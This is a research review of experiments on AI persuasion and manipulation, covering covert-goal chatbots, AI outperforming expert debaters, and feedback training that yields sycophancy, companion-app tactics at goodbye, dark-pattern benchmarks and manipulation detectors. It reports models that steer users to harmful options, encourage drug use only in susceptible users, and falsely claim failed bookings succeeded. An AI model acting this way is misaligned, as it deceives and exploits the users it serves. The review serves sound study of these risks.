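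The model had one of three sets of instructions. In the first, it was a neutral adviser and had to serve the user's interests. In the second, it had a hidden goal, and earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the good one. The third kept this goal and added a list of eleven manipulation techniques, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. The table shows how often people's favourite option changed from the good one to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

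| Instructions | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and techniques | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(These are the figures in the detailed results. The abstract gives different ones for purchases.)

The hidden goal had a large effect, and adding the techniques did not measurably increase it, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Each figure in the table is based on about 40 people who made three decisions each. Even if we treat the decisions as independent, the difference between the two manipulative versions has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for each kind of problem.

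Even the version without the list of techniques was told to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and weak points. All three versions had the user's Big Five scores, so the study didn't test an AI without a profile, although none of the five traits significantly predicted who would move towards a harmful option. When the model had the list, it mostly chose the gentler techniques. In conversations about purchases, it made an option sound enjoyable in 30% of its replies and changed the subject in 23%, but used false urgency in only 3%.

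Using persuasion techniques may also make people more likely to notice that an AI has an ulterior motive. Among people who discussed purchases, 11 of 38 mentioned signs of such a motive after talking with an AI that had a hidden goal and used techniques, compared with 5 of 38 when the AI had only the hidden goal and none of 40 when it was a neutral adviser. The difference between 11 and 5 could be due to chance.

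Akbulut and colleagues ran a far larger comparison at Google DeepMind, with the model Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in nine studies. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Others talked with a model that had the same kind of covert goal but instructions not to deceive them. The rest read one-sided arguments on cards. Participants could then act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know that.

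The table shows the share of people with each outcome. "Strengthened" covers people who started out neutral or agreeing with the persuader, and "reversed" covers people who started out disagreeing.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
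| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: view reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Investment: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplement: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Supplement: view reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplement: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
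| Supplement: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The two AI groups differed significantly on only 3 of the 12 outcomes: strengthened views on investments and both kinds of change in view on supplements. But the model instructed to manipulate did better on all 12 in the unrounded figures, so the instructions probably helped a little. Its average lead was 3.7 points across all 12 outcomes and 1 point across the six actions.

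Some of that gain may have come from making the model less tedious to talk to, rather than from manipulation. With only a covert goal, the model did worse on supplements than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information it had, and participants found it repetitive. They rated it more knowledgeable and more helpful when it was instructed to manipulate.

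In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to. People tended to change their views less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly when somebody was already resisting.

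### Differences between subjects and countries

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. For strengthened views, that ranking is entirely due to the weak investment cards. When the model had instructions to manipulate, 49% of people strengthened their view of an investment, compared with 56% for policies and 59% for supplements. The supplement cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the investment cards. The results for reversed views partly support the ranking, since the AI reversed more people's views on investments than on any other topic.

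Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policies and supplements, Indian participants were more willing to act even though fewer of them strengthened their views. These comparisons pool the people who talked with the AI and the people who read cards, so they don't show that an AI is better at manipulating people in one country than in another. The differences could reflect anything from how people use rating scales to what the bonus was worth to them.

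### From opinions to signatures

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested techniques for getting people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition or the treatment of pigs, while a control group talked with an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling. Only people who entered their name and email address on a separate website counted as having signed.

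In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points, and people gave an average of 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind it. The second experiment randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies, with about 1,000 people per strategy, and the share who signed rose by 19.7 points.

| Strategy | What the AI did | Effect on signing (pp) |
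|---|---|---|
| All combined | Chose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helped the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Moved from shared values to a pledge in small steps | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Aroused empathy and outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Described the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
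| Anticipated regret | Had the person imagine regretting inaction | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Showed what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Gave facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

All eight strategies clearly worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. The four reported as a range instead of a single figure averaged about 19 points. Commitment escalation, a relative of the foot-in-the-door technique, did about as well as helping people make a plan. Asking people to imagine their regret did no better than several approaches that most people would consider harmless.

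The second experiment had no group in which the AI tried to persuade people without a set strategy, so the table doesn't show how much any technique adds. Some of the 16 to 24 points may come from people spending a few minutes discussing the petition with an AI that is trying to get them to sign it. The first experiment came closer to testing this by giving some models a persuasion prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. These prompts raised signing by about 13 points, compared with 12 for a prompt to provide facts about the issue.

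In the second experiment, information on the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition and the worst for getting people to sign it. Across strategies, the effect on support did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing (r = 0.18). In the first experiment, the correlation across the 15 combinations of model and prompt was 0.05. If the pattern holds generally, most research on AI persuasion has measured the wrong thing, because it measures opinions rather than actions.

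These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only eight strategies, an r of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, and differences that small are easily lost in noise, as in the reliability paradox. And because the correlations compare strategies rather than individuals, a person's opinion could still be related to whether that person signs.

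A better reason to separate opinions from actions is that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. This finding was exploratory but plausible, since supporters have little room to become more supportive and may just need someone to ask them to sign. It also makes the large effects on signing less worrying in one respect, because much of the increase came from people acting on views they already held.

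### Why AI beats expert persuaders

If persuasion depends on psychological skill, debaters and fundraisers should have an advantage over an AI because they have practised many of these techniques for years. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, AI models and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy in typed conversations, with cash prizes for the best humans. The table compares each group's effect on people's opinions with that of a neutral chat.

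| Persuaders | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and later got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

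The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When slowed to human speed and limited to about 55 words per reply, the AI lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limits also reduced the AI's claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it made in a conversation, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they changed people's opinions. Once the researchers controlled for claim density, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on psychological approaches (stories, the other person's values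 or open questions) than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

Claim density can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 54%, or about 1.6 claims per conversation, so they must have gone from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made more than twice as many and only tied with them. The debaters seem to have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps because they chose better ones or fitted them better to what the other person had just said. Besides reducing the number of claims, the limits made people feel less understood by the AI and enjoy the conversation less, although the biggest falls were in how strong they found its arguments and how much they felt they had learned.

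The AI's lead over humans was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, defined by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. Only two of the 14 characteristics clearly affected its size. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position and among those who knew less about the issue. A single general strategy, providing information, therefore beat human experts with nearly every kind of person tested, which leaves little for a profile to add, at least when persuading people about policy.

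In the fourth experiment, people talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, one of the strategies from the petition experiment. But people also rated it higher than the canvassers for emotional appeal, for encouraging commitment and for four other techniques it hadn't been told to use. As the researchers point out, those ratings may reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so we can't use them to determine which technique worked.

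### Information or a shortcut?

Claim density could persuade people for two reasons. One is that the more an AI tells people, the more likely it is to mention something they didn't know and find important. The other is that people take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. That would be a shortcut like trusting a claim because they have heard it before, and an AI could exploit it just by writing more. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations.

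In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a new compulsory exam. Students whom the exam would not affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to take it were more persuaded by nine strong arguments than by three, but less persuaded by nine weak ones. People seem to judge arguments by their quality when they care about the question, and by their number when they don't.

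Some of the evidence on AI favours the first explanation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so padding alone isn't enough. People who felt they had learned more also changed their opinions more. But a long list of impressive statements can also make people feel they have learned something. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a smaller study in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. One of the researchers suggests that its longer words may have made it seem more authoritative, though she also credits its practical suggestions, such as specific vegan brands.

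In the experiments with experts, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied. People may have been relying on a mental shortcut, but a plausible falsehood can also persuade someone who weighs it carefully, so careful weighing doesn't guarantee honest influence.

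A better test would repeat Petty and Cacioppo's design with an AI, varying the strength of its claims separately from their number. None of these experiments did that. For now, I expect both processes to contribute, and the shortcut to matter more on questions people care little about.

People may also examine an AI's claims less closely than a human's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking with an AI and others with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to participants' belief that an AI can't change its mind, which makes arguing with it seem pointless.

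That effect may not be general. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI. Someone who believes in a conspiracy probably has more to defend than someone who likes to exercise in the morning. Tomaino's effect also doesn't easily explain why the AI beat the debaters, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, though many may have guessed from the instant 300-word replies. Such replies also leave little time to think of an objection.

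### How long the effects last

Attitudes that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, so how long an attitude lasts is another clue to how much scrutiny went into it. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments about the same policies again, and 2,782 answered.

| Persuader | Effect at the time (pp) | Effect months later (pp) | 95% interval months later |
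|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect. If people had accepted the AI's claims with less thought, we might have expected the reverse. But the human figure is so imprecise that the true share could be anything from zero to about a quarter, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that they did. In the researchers' 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The studies differ too much to fit a reliable curve to these numbers, but together they suggest that most of the effect disappears within the first year.

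When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could also no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on how much they gave. This may not matter to a persuader who needs a signature or a payment today, but one who wants to change how somebody votes next year probably has to keep talking to them. There is little evidence on whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people's convictions tended to persist even after repeated exposure to an AI's arguments.

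### Reach outside the laboratory

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them once you have it. Most people who receive an unexpected message from a political campaign don't spend 14 minutes discussing it.

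As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign contacts a million people, 1% of them complete a conversation, and each conversation has the 12.9-point effect measured in the experiments. Average support among the million rises by 0.13 points, of which about 0.02 points remain after ten months. If 10% complete a conversation, average support rises by 1.3 points. Raising the completion rate from 1% to 10% would help the campaign far more than any improvement in its persuasion techniques.

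AI compares well with existing campaign methods. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with standard campaign adverts in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, and found the models more persuasive. But an advert can reach people who never agreed to a conversation. AI also offers campaigns a useful saving, though this hardly gives them a new kind of power. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

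This research doesn't document large effects outside paid experiments. The experiments measured small actions, such as a signature or a donation of up to £1, rather than votes, large purchases or medical decisions. They also matched strangers in typed conversations, which may not show how persuasive canvassers can be at their best. The lack of field evidence doesn't prove that the effects are small, because hardly anyone outside the companies that run chatbots can observe their users' conversations.

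Simon's point about attention also applies less to those companies than to campaigns, because a company with a covert goal wouldn't need to find an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, and they start these conversations themselves.

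## Flattery, attachment and targeting learned from feedback

A company can end up with a chatbot that exploits its users by training it on what users approve of or what keeps them talking. The company needs no covert goal or theory of persuasion, and the chatbot may exploit weaknesses that nobody there has identified.

### How approval becomes a training signal

To train a model on user feedback, a company collects conversations and some measure of how each one went, such as a thumbs-up or how long the user stayed. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make replies that earned approval more likely in similar conversations, and those that earned disapproval less likely. The company releases the new version and repeats the process. The feedback doesn't record why a user approved, so if good advice and flattery both earn a thumbs-up, the algorithm reinforces both.

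Training on user feedback can teach a model to target particular users because it makes approved replies more likely in similar conversations. Suppose an honest reply wins approval from 60% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while a flattering reply wins approval from 20% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that is honest with everyone earns 59.4% approval, and one that flatters everyone earns 21.4%. A model that flatters only the susceptible users and is honest with the rest earns 60.6%, so training favours a model that can tell the two groups apart.

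The model needs strong cues to do this. With these numbers, flattery is worthwhile only if the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds 40%. To raise that chance from 2% to 40%, a cue has to be about 33 times as common among susceptible users as among everyone else. One worried remark probably wouldn't provide enough evidence, but months of conversation might.

Companies have used such signals on real users. In 2023 researchers at Chai, a companion app, trained a second model to predict whether a user would keep chatting and used it to choose among candidate replies, which made conversations up to 70% longer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy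 in check. The company had changed several things at once, so we can't be sure how much the ratings contributed.

### An adversary trained on people's choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gave an early demonstration that a machine can learn human weaknesses by trial and error, using a game that involved no language. People chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if the chosen square held a reward. Before each choice, a program called the adversary decided which squares held a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to give each square exactly 25 rewards over the game.

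Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game, then let the adversary practise against that network. When 157 new people played against the trained adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two squares were equally rewarding.

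The adversary mostly assigned the target square's rewards when the person was about to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. A second adversary, which had practised against a standard learning algorithm instead of the human imitation, used different tactics and reached only 58% against the imitation. The first adversary had therefore detected habits specific to people without being told what they were.

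In another experiment, people invested money with the adversary over ten rounds and it decided how much to return. When the researchers rewarded it for its own profit, it learned a confidence trick, returning large shares at first, then cutting them sharply and returning nothing in the last round. When they rewarded it for equal earnings instead, the same method produced a much fairer partner.

A third adversary had no information about the individual. People had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones, and the adversary could only choose when the rare shapes appeared. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The gain was smaller and came entirely from a weakness that people share, since they were more likely to make errors on the rare shapes as the task went on.

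George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, later modelled the choice and key-pressing tasks with a much simpler network. They found that people's behaviour before any manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be (r = −0.60), and that 36% of people resisted. Such a predictor would help anyone selecting targets, but if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, measurement noise alone can produce a negative correlation with that starting point. Choices between two squares for a cent also don't show how people would behave when making a decision they care about.

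### Singling out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After a few rounds, a therapy chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence to do so. A booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

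Those results follow largely from the design, since the researchers built users who reward bad behaviour. In a more informative test, only some of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when those who rewarded it made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice.

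The cues in this test were strong. The background descriptions implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the other users were independent. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so any reliable marker of susceptibility may be enough. Real users don't come with such descriptions, although a chatbot's saved note that someone fears failure is fairly close.

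A persuader loses accuracy when it first infers a trait and then predicts the person's response from that trait. Learned targeting also avoids this loss, because training on feedback links whatever the person wrote directly to the reply that worked.

The same selectivity makes the behaviour hard to notice. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cues. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing safety examples into the training data, but this did little, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Having another model discard harmful conversations helped in some settings but encouraged subtler methods in others. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk people out of travelling, for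 instance by bringing up the weather.

No real users took part, partly because exposing them to such a model would raise ethical problems. The GPT-4o episode suggests that real feedback can make a model more flattering towards people in general, but it doesn't show that a model would learn to single out the few who are easiest to harm.

### Flattery that people prefer

Sycophancy doesn't require targeting, because most people like to hear that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 language models explicitly endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 47% higher, which seems to mean 47 percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where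 strangers judge personal disputes. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

The models' rate on requests for advice leaves out replies that took no explicit position, which were the majority. The same applies to a third set of prompts, made up of 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions. The models endorsed 47% of the actions on which they took a position, but a typical model took a position on only about 1,400 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one action in ten.

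In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, people who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The sycophantic version mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain this. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference to the effect, so a system could exploit this weakness without a profile of the user.

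The experiment had no group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot, so some of the gap may come from the other version making people less sure of themselves, which might have been good for them. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, and people who intend to apologise often don't.

Training on approval would favour the sycophantic version, because people judged its replies to be about 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the sycophantic one, even though it left people less willing to make peace.

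### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and most earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of them respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers judged that the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never replied manipulatively. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%.

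To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Another 1,137 people each read one of these replies, though the neutral one was slightly different, and said how likely they would be to give up the app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
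|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that the tactics raised engagement by up to 14 times, which seems to refer to the number of messages. Measured by time, the most effective tactic kept people in the conversation about six times as long as the neutral farewell did, or 82 seconds longer.

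People stayed out of curiosity when promised one more thing to say, and the other tactics kept them partly by making them angry enough to write back and object. They didn't stay for enjoyment. Many remained polite, and in a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving. Since they had just said they were leaving, this is unusually clear evidence that a tactic worked against what people wanted.

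The most effective tactic was also the one that people minded least. When the companion had something more to say, people were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. User feedback would therefore tend to remove clumsier forms of manipulation but do little to discourage this one. Rewarding time spent on the app would strongly encourage it.

These apps may not have learned their tactics from feedback. Companies may have written the tactics into the models' instructions, or the models may have imitated clingy characters from fiction. Chai had published research on training for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them, so rewarding engagement doesn't inevitably produce them.

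### Attachment over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of repeated conversations in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk with a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to its internal activity. At a setting of +1, the model told jokes, claimed experiences of its own and expressed personal interest in the user, while at −1 it was cold and formal.

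In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. A company that collects ratings after one conversation, as is common in training, would therefore overestimate the lasting appeal of a relationship-seeking model almost threefold. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

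Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Across the month, people with a relationship-seeking version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and afterwards they were nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Their emotional and social health was no better. This sadness rose most in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, so part of it may be an ordinary reaction to an ending.

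Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they missed the AI more over time while liking it less. That share is hard to interpret by itself, since about a quarter of people would show this combination by chance if the two trends were unrelated noise. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters instead of politics, it was one more for every 11.

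The effects on liking and attachment peaked at a setting of about +0.5, because people found the warmest version off-putting. On the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, and newer models had been getting warmer. Companies could have caused this trend by following their users' ratings, but they could also have chosen it deliberately.

Letting the model remember earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. People felt that the warmer versions knew them better even when those versions had no memory. As with political persuasion, a manner that works on most people seems to have had more effect than information about the individual.

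### How common dark patterns are

Dark patterns are design features that steer users against their own intentions, such as a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for equivalent behavior, using 660 prompts written to provoke it. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to more categories and to models released up to 2025. Both used other language models to judge the replies. The second column of figures is for prompts in English.

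| | DarkBench | DarkBench+ |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 14 | Nearly 40 |
| Replies with a dark pattern | 48% | 29% |
| Best and worst model | 30% and 61% | 12% and 44% |
| Encouraging friendship with the user | 77% | 75% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 2% |

The fall from 48% to 29% doesn't show that models improved, because the prompts, categories and judges all changed. Neither figure measures how often dark patterns occur in ordinary use, since the prompts were designed to provoke them. Some categories also go beyond the usual meaning of the term. For example, both benchmarks count a reply as a dark pattern if it gives the user harmful content, even when the user asked for it.

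Friendship stands out among the results. Liu and colleagues found it in nearly every model, and even models that seldom pretend to be human readily act as a friend. Sycophancy looks rare by comparison, at 13% in DarkBench, but Kran and colleagues counted only replies that were at least slightly dishonest in order to reinforce the user's views. Cheng's much higher figures don't contradict this one, because a model can assure someone that they were right to shout at their sister without saying anything false.

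In the Center for Democracy & Technology report *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list 37 dark patterns that apply to chatbots. According to the Social Science Research Council, they started with hundreds of patterns that earlier researchers had described in other technology and kept those that were possible and relevant in a chatbot. The count therefore measures how many forms the problem could take, not how often each occurs.

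### Is it exploitation if nobody intends it?

Exploiting someone means using a known weakness of theirs for an end they would not endorse. But when an AI system learns a behaviour from feedback, it is unclear who knows about the weakness.

One answer is that nobody is exploiting anyone. The engineers wanted satisfied users, and the algorithm repeated whatever had earned approval. A catchy tune spreads because of a quirk of human memory, but we don't say it exploits its listeners. If the company failed to check what its chatbot had learned, it was negligent, and calling that exploitation blurs the difference between carelessness and preying on people.

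The other answer is that the system has the relevant knowledge even if no person does. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use because a user showed signs of dependence, and would have given the same user sound advice without them. A con artist who works by instinct likewise exploits his victims' weaknesses without being able to describe them. Williams and colleagues compare the learned behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular cue that an attacker normally has to plant, although no attacker planted this one.

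The second answer is more convincing for targeting, where the behaviour depends on the user's weakness, than for flattery aimed at everyone. It is also unclear whether people would endorse being flattered. Users of the companion apps had said they wanted to leave, but the people in Cheng's experiments preferred the sycophantic chatbot and wanted to use it again. Nobody asked them whether they would still want it after learning how it had affected their view of the conflict.

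When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's good. This is poor evidence of good or bad motives, because such text may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer.

The first answer may not hold for long, because companies measure how their changes affect users. Once a company finds that a reply keeps people online after they have said goodbye, it knows about the weakness. If it keeps the reply, it is exploiting those users in the ordinary sense.

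## Detecting exploitation

Someone who suspects that a chatbot exploits people can check its text for manipulative moves, compare how it treats different people, or look for changes in what people choose. Each method can miss exploitation that another would detect. An invented deadline on a shopping site is visible in the text. An advert for burglar alarms may contain only accurate figures, so the evidence lies in who receives it. When a companion app responds to a goodbye by saying it has one more thing to tell the user, the words are harmless and the same for everyone, so the evidence is that people stay longer.

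### Judging the text

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so researchers usually have a language model judge them. They define each manipulative cue, put a few labelled examples in the model's instructions, and ask it whether a reply contains the cue. They then compare its answers with human judgments of the same replies to measure recall (the share of manipulative replies that the model flags) and precision (the share of flagged replies that are manipulative).

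Akbulut and colleagues had their judge look for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the world around them. To check the judge, they collected 5,401 labels from crowd workers on 499 replies from 271 conversations, and more labels from academic experts on manipulation and persuasion.

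The judge agreed with the experts on 94.8% of clear examples, with a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 93.8%. A harder test set consisted of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On this set, the judge agreed with human raters only 57% of the time, and they confirmed 70% of its flags.

On a small sample of these hard replies, the experts' labels agreed only slightly with the judge's (an alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and not at all with laypeople's (−0.05). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge's idea of the cues is more stable than laypeople's. But 0.15 is barely better than chance, and I think the result mainly shows that people disagree about when an honest warning becomes an appeal to fear. More careful reading won't settle every case either, because the conversation doesn't show whether a warning exaggerates the real risk or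 whether the shop will keep to its deadline.

The researchers then ran the judge on their public policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Rates were higher in conversations with simulated participants, so tests that use a language model in place of a person may not show how often a chatbot manipulates real users.

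Cue rates are a poor guide to whether persuasion succeeds, because instructing the model to manipulate people barely increased the share it persuaded in these conversations. Counting cues can also miss the most effective tactics. For example, a reply full of plausible but false statistics might contain none of the eight cues.

### When manipulation is rare

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms if what it is looking for is rare. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and that a judge catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 replies:

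| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, about 14%, are correct. Catching every manipulative reply would raise the share of correct flags to 17%, because nearly all the errors are harmless replies flagged by mistake. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 62%.

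A company that punished a chatbot's operator for each flag would therefore be wrong six times out of seven. The same judge could still be used to find which of two chatbots manipulates more often. A chatbot that never manipulated anybody would get about 500 flags in 10,000 replies. If the other got 575, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in 50 comparisons. This works only if the judge's false alarm rate is the same for both chatbots, and it may not be if one has a warmer or more dramatic style.

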